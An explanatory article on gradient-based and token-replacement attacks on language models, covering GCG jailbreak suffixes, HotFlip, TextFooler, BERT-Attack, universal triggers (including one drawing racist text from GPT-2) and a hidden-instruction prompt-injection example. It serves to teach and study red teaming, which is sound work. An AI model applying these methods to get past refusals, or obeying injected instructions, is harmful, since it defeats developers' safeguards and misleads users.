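# Gradient-based and token-replacement attacks on language models, and how they relate to red teaming

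## Background: tokens, gradients, refusals and attackers

In a gradient-based or token-replacement attack, a computer program changes or adds a few small pieces of a language model's input to make the model fail. The program tries one replacement after another and keeps those that make the attacker's preferred output more likely. The result is often a string that no person would write. In red teaming, people or other language models look for many of the same failures by writing prompts in ordinary language and checking how the model under test responds.

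The two approaches have separate histories. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, traces attacks on learned classifiers back to work on spam filters in 2004 and earlier. It dates the effective use of gradients to 2013, when two groups discovered it independently. Attacks on chatbots were at first written by hand, by users who typed in elaborate scenarios. Automated search mostly failed on these models until Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) made it work with a method called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), described in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*.

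### From text to probabilities

Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, trained models never to use the word "purple" and then asked them questions that invite it, such as "What color do you get when you mix red and blue?" The question is harmless, but the developer has forbidden its answer, so an attacker has a target.

Before a model can process the question, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into tokens. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a single character. Every token comes from a fixed list called the vocabulary, which typically has 50,000 to 200,000 entries. Most common English words are one token each, so the question is about a dozen tokens long. Other languages need more tokens per word. For example, Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in the twelve-word German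 title of a paper by Einstein.

The model then replaces each token with its embedding, a vector of numbers adjusted during training so that tokens with similar uses lie close together. This lookup can be written as a multiplication. Let $e$ be a one-hot vector as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 at the token's position and 0 everywhere else, and let $E$ be the table whose rows are the embeddings. Then $e^\top E$ is the token's embedding. Writing the lookup this way lets an attacker calculate how the model's output would change if the numbers in $e$ changed.

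From the embeddings, the network computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, written $p(x_{n+1} \mid x_{1:n})$: the probability that $x_{n+1}$ comes next, given the $n$ tokens so far. To produce a reply, the software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole reply of $H$ tokens is therefore a product:

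$$p(x_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n}) = \prod_{i=1}^{H} p(x_{n+i} \mid x_{1:n+i-1})$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that after the colour question a model gives "You" a probability of 0.6, then "get" 0.9, then "purple" 0.8. The reply "You get purple" has probability 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.432. One unlikely token makes the whole reply unlikely. If "purple" had probability 0.001 instead, the reply's probability would be 0.00054.

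The tokens $x_{1:n}$ include more than the user's question. Chat software puts the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, before the user's text and adds markers that show where the user's turn begins and where the reply should start. The user controls only the text between these markers.

### Loss, gradient and the trouble with text

A search needs a number to push down, and that number is the loss. Zou and colleagues use the negative logarithm of the probability of a target string $x^\star$, the text whose probability the attacker wants to raise:

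$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p(x^\star_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n})$$

The logarithm turns the product into a sum with one term per token. A loss near zero means the model will almost certainly produce the target. With natural logarithms, "You get purple" has a loss of 0.84 when the probability of "purple" is 0.8, and 7.52 when it is 0.001.

The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each number the loss depends on. Each slope is the rate at which the loss changes when that number changes slightly and the others stay fixed. To train a model, developers compute the slopes with respect to its weights, the numbers inside the network, and repeatedly adjust each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker who has the weights can keep them fixed and compute the slopes with respect to the input instead.

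With images this works almost at once, because a pixel's brightness is already a number and a slightly different brightness is still a valid pixel. *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* (2019) describes the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. It shifts every number in the image $x$ by the same tiny amount $\varepsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its slope:

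$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x C)$$

$C$ is the model's loss on the correct label, which the attacker wants to increase. Each pixel changes too little to see, but there are a great many pixels, and all the changes help increase $C$.

Text can't be changed in such small steps. No token lies one per cent of the way from "red" to "rose". An attacker can change the embedding of "red" by one per cent, but the result generally won't match any token that someone could type. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) identifies two difficulties: it is unclear how to measure the distance between two sentences, and ordinary gradients can't be taken with respect to discrete inputs. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) adds that readers notice altered words, and that an altered word may alter the meaning. Changing one pixel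 never turns a cat into another animal, but changing "blue" to "white" in the colour question changes the right answer to pink.

An attacker who only wants a forbidden reply has fewer constraints. Zou and colleagues leave the user's request intact and add tokens after it, so the request keeps its meaning, and it hardly matters to the attacker if the addition looks odd. The search is still large, because a suffix of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can take about $10^{94}$ forms. Changing just one token of a given suffix gives about a million alternatives, and checking each one exactly requires running the model. Slopes with respect to the one-hot vectors give a quick estimate of which swaps are worth checking.

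The estimate can be poor. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues point out that a small change of wording can change a model's behaviour greatly and in ways that are hard to predict. They still rated gradient-based attacks on text as unreliable, more than a decade after the same idea had worked on images.

### Safety training and refusals

Pretraining on web text teaches a model to continue almost any kind of document, including harmful ones. Jurafsky and Martin list three later stages. In instruction tuning, the model learns from examples to answer questions and follow instructions. Preference alignment takes a chosen and a rejected reply to the same prompt and adjusts the weights to make the chosen one more likely. The final stage trains the model to reason, using problems with checkable answers.

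In their sample pair for preference alignment, a user asks how to embezzle money. The chosen reply calls embezzlement a felony and declines to help, while the rejected reply starts to explain. A refusal is a reply that declines a request, and safety training is the part of training that makes a model refuse requests that break the developer's policy.

Kim and colleagues built a small-scale version of refusal training. They had ChatGPT write 3,552 questions on 17 topics that invite the word "purple", collected pairs of replies with and without the word, and used the pairs to train three models of about seven billion parameters to avoid it. The models avoided the word on 11 to 15 per cent of the test questions before training, and on all of them after training with the method Kim and colleagues favoured. When asked about mixing red and blue, one trained model answered that the result is a colour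 intermediate between the two. This is more an evasion than a refusal, but the training is of the same kind. The toy rule also has an advantage over a real policy. Nobody can dispute whether a reply contains "purple", so any failure lies in the enforcement and not in a vague definition of harm.

It did fail. The training had made "purple" very unlikely after ordinary questions, but not impossible. Kim and colleagues used GCG to find suffixes that made the reply start with "Purple", and with these suffixes the trained models kept to the rule at most 3.5 per cent of the time. The search did take more computation after training. For one model, a 20-token suffix found in 100 steps had been enough before training, but afterwards the search needed at least 100 tokens and more than 500 steps.

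These were small models from 2023, and developers have since added more layers of protection. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) reported that sophisticated attackers still succeeded around half the time when they had ten attempts.

### Classifier errors, jailbreaks and prompt injections

The colour question could be used in quite different attacks. For example, a school website might use a model to sort questions by subject, and an attacker might add a few tokens that make the model file this one under sport. This is a classification error, because the model chose a wrong label from a fixed list, but it didn't break any rule about what it may say. A language model can do such sorting by comparing the probabilities of two next tokens, as when Jurafsky and Martin compare "positive" with "negative" after a sentence about a film star. The attacker's loss is then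 the negative log probability of the wrong label.

A jailbreak does break one. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences, starts from a request $P_{\text{harm}}$ that a safety-trained model $M$ would normally refuse. The attacker applies some transformation $\mathcal{T}$ to get $P_j = \mathcal{T}(P_{\text{harm}})$, and succeeds if

$$\mathrm{Judge}(M(P_j),\, P_{\text{harm}}) = \text{true}$$

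The judge receives the original request rather than the transformed one, because the transformation may have disguised what the attacker wanted. Under the purple rule, $\mathcal{T}$ appends a suffix to the question and the judge is a text search for one word. Real policies require a judge that is more prone to error than a text search.

Nasr and colleagues distinguish jailbreaks, in which the user works against the model's designer, from prompt injections, in which a third party works against the user. *Beware EviLLM* (2026) observes that it is often unclear who the victim of a jailbreak is. Prompt injection has a clearer victim. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page about mixing paint, and the page's owner has hidden an instruction in it to recommend the owner's brand. If the assistant follows the instruction, the user gets a bad summary.

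Writers use the term "prompt injection" inconsistently. Willison (2024), a programmer and blogger, complained that people kept saying it when they meant jailbreaking. Vassilev and colleagues and *From Models to Services* (2026) call an injection "direct" when users override the developer's instructions with their own, and "indirect" when the instructions arrive in retrieved material, so a jailbreak can be a direct injection. Reserving "prompt injection" for the third party's attack makes it clear who is attacking whom.

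The search algorithm barely changes between a suffix jailbreak and a prompt injection. The attacker picks a different target string and puts the optimised tokens after the request in a jailbreak, or inside a web page in an injection.

### What the attacker can see

Access matters more to the algorithm. Suppose that adding one token after the colour question would raise the probability of "Purple" as the first word of the reply from 0.001 to 0.004. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which may single out that token before the attacker tries it. An attacker with black-box access that includes output probabilities has to try the token, but will see the fourfold rise and keep it. An attacker who sees only text will almost certainly get an evasive answer with or without the token, and so can't tell that it helped. That attacker must find another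 way to score attempts, or run the search on a model whose weights are available and hope that the resulting string also works on the target model.

Researchers use different labels for the middle case. Nasr and colleagues count access to output scores as a form of black-box access, whereas *May I have your Attention?* (2025) calls it grey-box. Vassilev and colleagues use "gray-box" more broadly for partial knowledge of a model, such as knowing its architecture but not its parameters.

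Vassilev and colleagues grant that white-box access is a very strong assumption, and justify it mainly as a way to test a system against the worst case. It is the normal situation for open-weight models, because their developers publish the weights and anyone with suitable hardware can compute the gradients. The International AI Safety Report put these models less than a year behind the leading closed ones in November 2025. Outsiders can use closed models only through an app or a programming interface, and the developer decides whether that interface returns probabilities.

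### Red teaming and the comparison with token search

Vassilev and colleagues define red teaming as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system, often by adversarial methods. This definition is broad enough that a token search can be one of a red team's tools. In prompt-generation red teaming, by contrast, people or another model write readable prompts.

To get around the purple rule, a red teamer might ask for a children's story about a plum, or claim to be checking the labels on a box of crayons. A token search would keep the question about red and blue word for word and look for a string to add after it. Nasr and colleagues describe both as a single loop in which the attacker proposes candidates, scores them, selects the best and updates how it proposes new ones. The two differ mostly in where the proposals come from. A gradient-based search requires access to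 the weights and can find strings that nobody would think of writing. A person or a model that writes prompts can work from text replies alone, using knowledge of language and of what people ask, and a developer can read the resulting prompt and often guess why it worked. How the approaches compare then depends on whether they expose the same weaknesses and on the resources each uses per failure found.

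## How a gradient proposes a token swap

A gradient gives the effect of tiny changes to an input, but someone attacking a text model has to replace whole tokens. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) still uses the gradient to rank possible replacements, because this takes little computation. Its attack makes a text classifier choose a wrong label. GCG, the later search for jailbreak suffixes, starts by ranking replacements the same way.

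### One forward and one backward pass

HotFlip first runs the classifier on the text and computes the loss. This is the forward pass. The backward pass then works from the loss back through the network to the input, and gives a slope for every number in every token's embedding. From here on, let $e$ stand for the embedding of the token now at some position, $e'$ for the embedding of a possible replacement, and $g$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at that position. The predicted effect of the swap is

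$$\Delta \mathcal{L} \approx (e' - e)\cdot g$$

The attacker computes this score by multiplying each number in $e' - e$ by the matching slope in $g$ and adding the results. The score is a first-order approximation because it uses the slopes at $e$ and ignores how they change on the way to $e'$. The prediction would be exact if the slopes stayed the same, but they usually don't. An attacker who wants to lower the loss looks for the most negative score. Ebrahimi and colleagues want to raise the classifier's loss on the correct label, so they look for the most positive score.

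Their own formula uses slopes with respect to one-hot vectors, but it gives the same number. Let $u$ be the current token's one-hot vector, so that $e = u^\top E$. Raising entry $b$ of $u$ slightly adds a little of $E_b$, the embedding of token $b$, to the input. The slope for that entry is therefore $E_b \cdot g$. Replacing token $a$ with token $b$ takes entry $a$ from 1 to 0 and entry $b$ from 0 to 1, so the predicted change is

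$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial u_b} - \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial u_a} = E_b\cdot g - E_a\cdot g = (e' - e)\cdot g$$

The method takes little compute because $g$ doesn't depend on the candidate token. Multiplying $E$ by $g$ scores the whole vocabulary at one position, and a single backward pass supplies $g$ for every position. One forward and one backward pass are therefore enough to estimate the effect of every single-token swap in the text.

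### When the estimate is wrong

Suppose that embeddings had only two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and that the loss was

$$L(x, y) = 1 + 0.25x^2 - y + 1.5y^2$$

The current token's embedding is $(1, 0)$, so the loss is 1.25. The slopes in $x$ and $y$ are $0.5x$ and $-1 + 3y$, so the gradient at this point is $g = (0.5, -1)$. The attacker wants to lower the loss and has three candidate replacement tokens.

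| Candidate | Embedding | Predicted change | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 1) | −1.5 | +0.25 |
| B | (2, 1) | −0.5 | +1.25 |
| C | (0, 0.5) | −1.0 | −0.375 |

For A, $e' - e$ is $(-1, 1)$, so the score is $-1 \times 0.5 + 1 \times (-1) = -1.5$. The one-hot version gives the same score because the slope is −1 for A's entry and 0.5 for the current token's, a difference of −1.5.

A has the best score but raises the loss. From the starting point, increasing $y$ lowers the loss only until $y$ reaches one third, after which the loss climbs again. A jumps all the way to $y = 1$, while C stops at 0.5, where the loss is still below its starting value. An attacker who relied on the ranking would choose A and get a loss of 1.5, but running the model on the top two candidates would show that C gives a lower loss of 0.875. The gradient is therefore better for narrowing down the candidates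 than for choosing the final swap.

Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019), in *White-to-Black*, tested this on a classifier that detects toxic comments. Plain HotFlip, always following the single best-scoring swap, needed 13.8 character changes on average to get a toxic comment past the classifier, while random changes needed 56. The estimate was clearly informative. But Gil and colleagues warn that it "is not guaranteed to be correct", and they built a version that uses gradients to discard most swaps and then runs the classifier on many of the rest. This version needed only 3.2 changes, against 4.5 for the best variant that relied on the estimates alone, though each attack took almost three times as long. (They wanted efficient attacks mainly as training data for a model that generates such changes itself.)

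### Several flips in a row

One swap is often not enough, and each swap changes the gradient, so HotFlip recomputes the gradient after each one. A greedy search keeps only the best-scoring swap at each step. Ebrahimi and colleagues preferred a beam search, which keeps the $b$ best partial sequences, extends each by one swap, and again keeps the best $b$. A sequence's score is the sum of the estimates for its swaps. For $r$ swaps, the search takes on the order of $br$ forward passes and as many backward passes. Checking every swap exactly would multiply the number of forward passes by the length of the text and the size of the alphabet. With a beam of 10, eight swaps, a text of 200 characters and an alphabet of 96, exact checking would take roughly 1.5 million forward passes, whereas the beam search takes about 80 forward and 80 backward passes.

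The classifier in Ebrahimi and colleagues' main experiments reads text one character at a time, so its tokens are characters and a swap is a typo. It sorts items from AG's News, a standard collection, into world, sports, business and science or technology. HotFlip can also insert and delete characters. Either change shifts the later letters of the word by one place, so HotFlip treats it as a run of swaps. Long runs would otherwise get large scores just because of their length, so HotFlip divides the score of a run of $N$ swaps by $\sqrt{2N}$. About 80 per cent of its changes were plain swaps.

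The classifier labelled a story about the 100th birthday of Soweto, a South African township, as world news with 57 per cent confidence. After the attack changed "mood" to "mooP", it labelled the story as science and technology with 95 per cent confidence. To avoid changing the meaning, the attack could only turn words into non-words, and it could alter at most 10 per cent of the characters. On average it altered 4.18 per cent. The beam search succeeded on more than nine texts in ten, even when Ebrahimi and colleagues counted only errors that the classifier made with at least 90 per cent confidence. The greedy search did worse, especially at high confidence.

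The typos had little effect on people. Crowd workers sorted 300 clean items and 300 altered ones that had all fooled the classifier, and their median accuracy was 87.49 per cent on the clean items and 85.71 per cent on the altered ones. Training the classifier on HotFlip's typos only reduced the attack's success rate from 98.16 to 69.32 per cent. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute the classifier's remaining failures to the difference between the quick one-pass attack used in training and the full beam search used in testing.

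Words were harder to swap, because a new word can change what a sentence means. Changing "good" to "bad" in a film review may well change a classifier's verdict, but the verdict should change, since the review now says something different. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore allowed a swap only between words of the same part of speech whose embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.8 (a score of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction), and they left common words like "the" alone. With at most two swaps per sentence, they fooled a sentiment classifier on only 41 sentences, 2 per cent of those it had classified correctly. One of these sentences called "Enigma" a good name for such an obtuse film. Changing "good" to "terrific" fooled the classifier, although the review was no more favourable to the film.

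### Word substitution without gradients

Two years later, *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin et al., 2019) reported that TextFooler, an attack that doesn't use gradients, had far higher success with word swaps. TextFooler needs only the classifier's label and confidence scores. It deletes each word in turn, records how much the confidence in the correct label drops, and starts with the word that causes the largest drop. For that word it collects up to 50 neighbours from a set of embeddings designed to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart. It discards any with the wrong part of speech, and any that make the whole sentence too different from the original according to a second model. If one of the remaining words changes the label, the attack ends. Otherwise TextFooler keeps the replacement that lowers the confidence most and moves on to the next word.

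Ranking words by deleting them one at a time takes one query per word, whereas a gradient would cover all positions at once. Deletion does find effective positions to change, though. Jin and colleagues tested this on BERT, a 2018 language model that they had trained to classify short film reviews. It classified 11.5 per cent of reviews correctly when they used the ranking to choose which words to change, compared with 68.3 per cent when they changed the same share of words at random positions.

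*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) used BERT to suggest the replacements. BERT's pretraining consists largely of guessing hidden words from the words on both sides, so its suggestions tend to fit the sentence. BERT-Attack leaves the original word visible, because if "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", "dog" would fit just as well. The table shows the effect of both attacks on BERT classifiers, with accuracy in per cent and the average number of queries per text.

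| Task | Accuracy before | After TextFooler | After BERT-Attack | Queries, TextFooler | Queries, BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 95.6 | 6.6 | 5.1 | 743 | 273 |
| IMDB film reviews | 90.9 | 13.6 | 11.4 | 1,134 | 454 |
| AG's News | 94.2 | 12.5 | 10.6 | 357 | 213 |
| Fake news | 97.8 | 19.3 | 15.5 | 4,403 | 1,558 |
| SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 89.4 | 4.0 | 7.4 | 60 | 16 |

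### Did the meaning survive?

These figures measure model errors only if the changes to the text left the correct answer the same. Jin and colleagues asked two judges to label original and altered texts, and the labels agreed for 92 per cent of short film reviews and 85 per cent of SNLI pairs. In Li and colleagues' own check, three judges were nearly as accurate on altered IMDB reviews as on the originals (85 against 91 per cent). On MNLI, another test of whether one sentence follows from another, their accuracy fell from 90 to 70 per cent, which casts some doubt on whether the correct answers stayed the same. Li and colleagues acknowledge that BERT sometimes suggests antonyms or irrelevant words.

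Earlier surveys had asked people whether the original and altered texts were similar. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) thought this was too lenient, because most people will call two long passages similar if only a few words differ. When they asked instead whether the changes preserved the meaning, TextFooler's texts scored 3.28 out of 5, close to "not sure". In one altered review, "surprisingly romantic ride" had become "surprisingly sappy motorbike". Morris and colleagues then raised the similarity thresholds until judges agreed, on average, that the meaning was preserved, and added a grammar checker. TextFooler's success rate fell from 85–95 per cent, depending on the task, to 5–15 per cent.

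Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) went further in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, estimating that 96 to 99 per cent of successful attacks by TextFooler, BERT-Attack and two similar methods fail to preserve meaning. They showed crowd workers one swap at a time with the words around it and asked whether the meaning survived. Only 24 per cent of TextFooler's swaps and 7 per cent of BERT-Attack's scored above "somewhat agree". An attack counted as valid only if all its swaps did, so a TextFooler attack with three swaps would have about a $0.24^3$, or 1.4 per cent, chance of being valid. This standard is severe, because a swap can alter a sentence's meaning without making a bad review good. Hauser and colleagues also found that thresholds as strict as those of Morris and colleagues reject some swaps that people accept.

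Much of the trouble comes from the lists of candidates. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) checked 30 candidates for each word against WordNet, a database of word senses. With the embeddings that TextFooler uses, only about one in 30 was a synonym, and usually for the wrong sense of the word, as "urge" would be for "recommend" in "I highly recommend it". BERT's suggestions contained even fewer synonyms. These counts are probably too low, because WordNet doesn't list every acceptable substitute, but hardly by enough to make most of the candidates acceptable.

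In the largest of these surveys, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked 378 people about short reviews altered by nine attacks. People correctly labelled 88.8 per cent of the originals and 85.9 per cent of TextFooler's versions, which was not a statistically significant difference. They correctly labelled 71.1 per cent of BERT-Attack's versions, which was significantly worse. So TextFooler's texts seem to keep their sentiment even where they lose their exact meaning, and most of the classifier's mistakes on them are real mistakes. BERT-Attack's slightly better results in the table are probably partly due to swaps that changed the correct label. Both attacks were noticeable. People thought a computer had produced more than 60 per cent of each attack's texts, compared with 21 per cent of the originals.

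Readers may notice fewer changes in longer documents. Dyrmishi and colleagues used texts of at most 50 words. In *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), a study of attacks on automated peer review, people looked for the altered paragraph in a research paper. Even readers who knew the paper contained synonym swaps had difficulty finding them.

The same weakness remains in newer attacks that use only the model's predicted label. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) replaces random words with synonyms until the label changes, then tries further substitutions to bring the text closer to the original. With at most 50 queries per text, it changed GPT-4o's label on 72 per cent of short film reviews, but altered a fifth of the words. Ten volunteers also labelled reviews that *LBA* had altered to make BERT misclassify them. They were right on 90.6 per cent of the long IMDB reviews but only 70.4 per cent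 of the short reviews, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

All these attacks, with or without gradients, require a new search for every text. HotFlip's gradients describe the loss around one input, and a word that changes the model's prediction for one review may do nothing in the next. TextFooler's 1,134 queries produce a single altered IMDB review. To find a universal trigger, the attacker instead searches over many inputs for one sequence that works on all of them, so each input doesn't need its own search.

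## Universal triggers: one string for every input

An attacker can find a universal trigger by averaging HotFlip's gradients over many inputs. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) did this for text classifiers, question-answering models and the language model GPT-2. The attack adds tokens to the start or end of a text rather than replacing words in it, because different texts don't share words to replace. Anyone who has the trigger can use it on new inputs without access to the model's weights.

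### A loss averaged over a dataset

The attacker looks for the trigger $t_{adv}$ that solves

$$\arg\min_{t_{adv}} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \mathcal{T}} \left[ \mathcal{L}(\tilde{y}, f(t_{adv}; t)) \right]$$

Here $t$ is a text from the dataset $\mathcal{T}$, the semicolon joins the trigger to the text, $f$ is the model and $\tilde{y}$ is the label the attacker wants. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over texts, so the best trigger has the lowest average loss.

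The search starts with a repeated filler word, such as "the the the". The program puts this trigger before every text in a batch, such as positive film reviews, and computes the gradient of the loss at each trigger position. It averages the gradients over the batch to get $\bar{g}$, then scores every possible replacement with HotFlip's formula, $(e' - e)\cdot\bar{g}$. Because the trigger is the same in every text, this score equals the average of the replacement's scores on the individual texts. Suppose one word is predicted to change the loss by −3 on one review and +2 on another, while a second word is predicted to change it by −1 on both. The averages are −0.5 and −1, so the second word ranks higher, even though the first has a much larger predicted drop in loss on one review.

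The estimates can be wrong, so the program uses them only to make a shortlist of candidates for each position. It runs the model on the batch with each candidate for the first position and keeps the trigger or triggers with the lowest true loss. It repeats this for each remaining position in order, then computes new gradients on another batch and starts again from the first position. For film reviews, Wallace and colleagues tried 20 candidates per position and kept one trigger at a time, so each pass over three words tested 60 triggers.

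Trying more candidates greatly improved the results. Beam search, which keeps several triggers at once, hardly helped against classifiers but helped a lot in question answering. Searches from different random starting points ended with similar losses, which suggests that many triggers work about equally well.

### Film reviews and inference

Wallace and colleagues searched for triggers on one part of each dataset and tested them on another. They banned words that express sentiment, since these could change a text's correct label. For a classifier of film reviews, the search found "zoning tapping fiennes", which lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2 to 29.1 per cent when placed in front of them. "Comedy comedy blutarsky" lowered accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6 to 23.6 per cent. Longer triggers had a larger effect. On positive reviews, accuracy was 46 per cent with a one-word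 trigger and 13 per cent with a ten-word trigger.

Natural language inference was even easier to attack. Each item in the SNLI dataset has a premise and a hypothesis, and the model decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither (the "neutral" label). Wallace and colleagues searched for trigger words using the averaged gradients of two models and left a third model out of the search. Putting the single word "nobody" before the hypothesis cut accuracy on entailment items from about 90 per cent to 0.5 per cent or less in all three models. One of them labelled 99.43 per cent of these items as contradictions. The best words for neutral items cut accuracy by 64 to 81 points on average, but contradiction items lost only 8 to 19 points.

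Some of the models' new labels may be reasonable. "Nobody" can reverse what a hypothesis asserts, and "sad", another effective trigger, can add a detail that the premise doesn't support. The models' response to "championship", which also took entailment accuracy below 1 per cent, is harder to defend. Wallace and colleagues don't report having people check the altered examples.

### Planting an answer

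SQuAD is a collection of questions about paragraphs, and a model answers each question by picking out a stretch of the paragraph. The attacker chooses a false answer, puts it at the start of the paragraph and searches for surrounding words that make the model choose it. Wallace and colleagues planted "new york" for questions that begin with "where", "january 2014" for "when", "donald trump" for "who" and a violent phrase for "why". They counted an attack as successful only if the model's answer matched the planted one exactly.

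They searched for triggers on a simple model called BiDAF, using either one copy or two copies with different random starts. They then tested the triggers on other models, including a version of BiDAF with ELMo embeddings, which depend on a word's context. The table gives the success rate, in per cent, of the better of the two triggers in each case.

| Question | Planted answer alone, BiDAF | Full trigger, BiDAF | Full trigger, ELMo version | Shortened trigger, ELMo version |
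|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 0.6 | 31.6 | 49.7 | 72.9 |
| Who | 13.8 | 48.3 | 7.3 | 9.5 |
| When | 28.6 | 44.0 | 31.4 | 42.8 |
| Where | 16.9 | 46.7 | 30.7 | 51.3 |

The last column shows the effect of deleting tokens from the trigger. Deletions always reduced success on the original BiDAF, but some increased it on the ELMo version. Some tokens evidently helped only against the model used in the search. Wallace and colleagues had to query the ELMo version to find out which tokens to delete, so this attack needs some access to its target.

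Using two copies of BiDAF in the search made most triggers transfer better. The "where" trigger found with one copy worked on 5.9 per cent of questions with the ELMo version, while the trigger found with two copies worked on 30.7 per cent. Triggers for chat models have since transferred much less reliably. The words around the planted answer also worked with other answers. When "los angeles" replaced "new york", success on BiDAF rose slightly, to 49.2 per cent.

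### Drawing racist text from GPT-2

GPT-2 writes text instead of choosing an answer, and it continues each user's text differently, so a trigger can't produce one fixed reply every time. Wallace and colleagues aimed at a kind of content instead. They wrote thirty racist statements and searched for six tokens that would make the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, more likely to write such things. For a target statement $y$, the loss was

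$$\sum_{i=1}^{|y|} \log\left(1 - p(y_i \mid t_{adv}, t, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})\right)$$

averaged over statements and user inputs, though leaving out the user inputs worked about as well. Lowering this loss raises the probability of the target tokens, as lowering $-\log p$ does. The difference is in the weighting: this loss pushes hardest on target tokens that are already likely, and $-\log p$ on those that are still unlikely.

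They then had the model write 100 passages from the trigger alone and labelled them by hand. They found that 98 were offensive or about race, and 63 were explicitly racist. (A breakdown in the appendix adds up to 110 per cent, so at least one of its figures is wrong.) The trigger ended with the name of a racial group, but that name alone produced only 2 explicitly racist passages out of 100. The same trigger also worked on the 345-million-parameter GPT-2, whose passages were more fluent and were explicitly racist in 58 cases out of 100. Neither model had any safety training, so the attack did not have to get past refusals.

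### What triggers revealed about models

Wallace and colleagues used triggers to analyze models as well as to attack them. A word that changes the label of nearly every text must exploit something general in how the model works, whereas an attack on a single review may succeed only because of a quirk in that review's wording.

For SNLI the explanation lay largely in the data. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses, and many of them took shortcuts. An easy way to contradict a sentence about a man playing a guitar, for example, is to write that nobody is playing. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that such patterns, called dataset artifacts, were enough to classify about two thirds of SNLI correctly. They measured the link between a word and a label by pointwise mutual information (PMI):

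$$\mathrm{PMI}(word, class) = \log \frac{p(word, class)}{p(word)\,p(class)}$$

PMI is zero if the word is equally common under that label and elsewhere. Suppose a word appears in 1 per cent of hypotheses, a third of hypotheses are contradictions, and 0.9 per cent of hypotheses are contradictions containing the word. The word and the label then occur together 2.7 times as often as they would by chance, so the PMI is about 1.

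Wallace and colleagues ranked the words in SNLI by their PMI with each label. "Nobody" came first for contradiction, and most other trigger words ranked close to the top for the label they produced. When used as triggers, "no" and "tv", which have very high PMI for contradiction, cut one model's accuracy on entailment items to 2.26 and 1.45 per cent, respectively. An attacker could have found these words by counting, without gradients.

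The attack probably worked less well on the contradiction items because of another artifact. Models tend to predict entailment when the hypothesis repeats many words from the premise. A fixed trigger can't repeat those words, because they differ from premise to premise.

The same artifacts turn up in more recent work. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the top signs of contradiction for a model that sees only the hypothesis. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that such models also do well on data written by language models, so replacing the crowd workers doesn't remove the artifacts.

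Word counts explained much less about SQuAD. "Because" has the highest PMI of any word near the answers to "why" questions, and it does appear in the "why" trigger. But when Wallace and colleagues built triggers from high-PMI words, even the best of twenty attempts was only slightly better than the planted answer alone. When they cut every question down to its first word, such as "who?", and applied the original triggers again, BiDAF gave the planted answer every time for "who", "when" and "where", and 96 per cent of the time for "why". So the model was relying heavily on the type of answer, such as a date for "when", and the trigger supplied an answer of that type in a convincing context. The order of the words around the answer mattered most for "why", where shuffling them reduced average success from 31.6 to 1.7 per cent.

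An attacker may not need the dataset to find triggers. *MINIMAL* (2021) describes a method that uses a classifier to generate inputs typical of each class and then searches for triggers on those inputs. These triggers cut accuracy on film reviews by more than 70 per cent for both classes.

### Triggers that read more naturally

A simple filter would catch "zoning tapping fiennes" because its words are rare. Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) report in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* that these words have an average frequency of 14 in the review collection, compared with 6,700 for the words of ordinary reviews. They looked for less conspicuous triggers with a text generator that turns a vector of random numbers into a phrase. Their search uses gradients to adjust the vector instead of swapping tokens directly. It keeps the vector near its starting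 point because the generator's text gets worse when the vector strays too far. They ran the search from 256 starting points and chose the phrase that best combined damage to the classifier with a low loss under GPT-2.

One trigger for positive reviews was "the accident forced the empty windows shut down". The table compares the classifiers' accuracy, in per cent, on these triggers and on ones from Wallace and colleagues' method. All the triggers are eight words long.

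| Texts | No trigger | Natural trigger | Wallace and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 89.0 | 27.0 | 15.5 |
| Negative reviews | 82.6 | 8.6 | 2.9 |
| SNLI, entailment | 89.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SNLI, neutral | 86.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| SNLI, contradiction | 79.8 | 26.8 | 23.0 |

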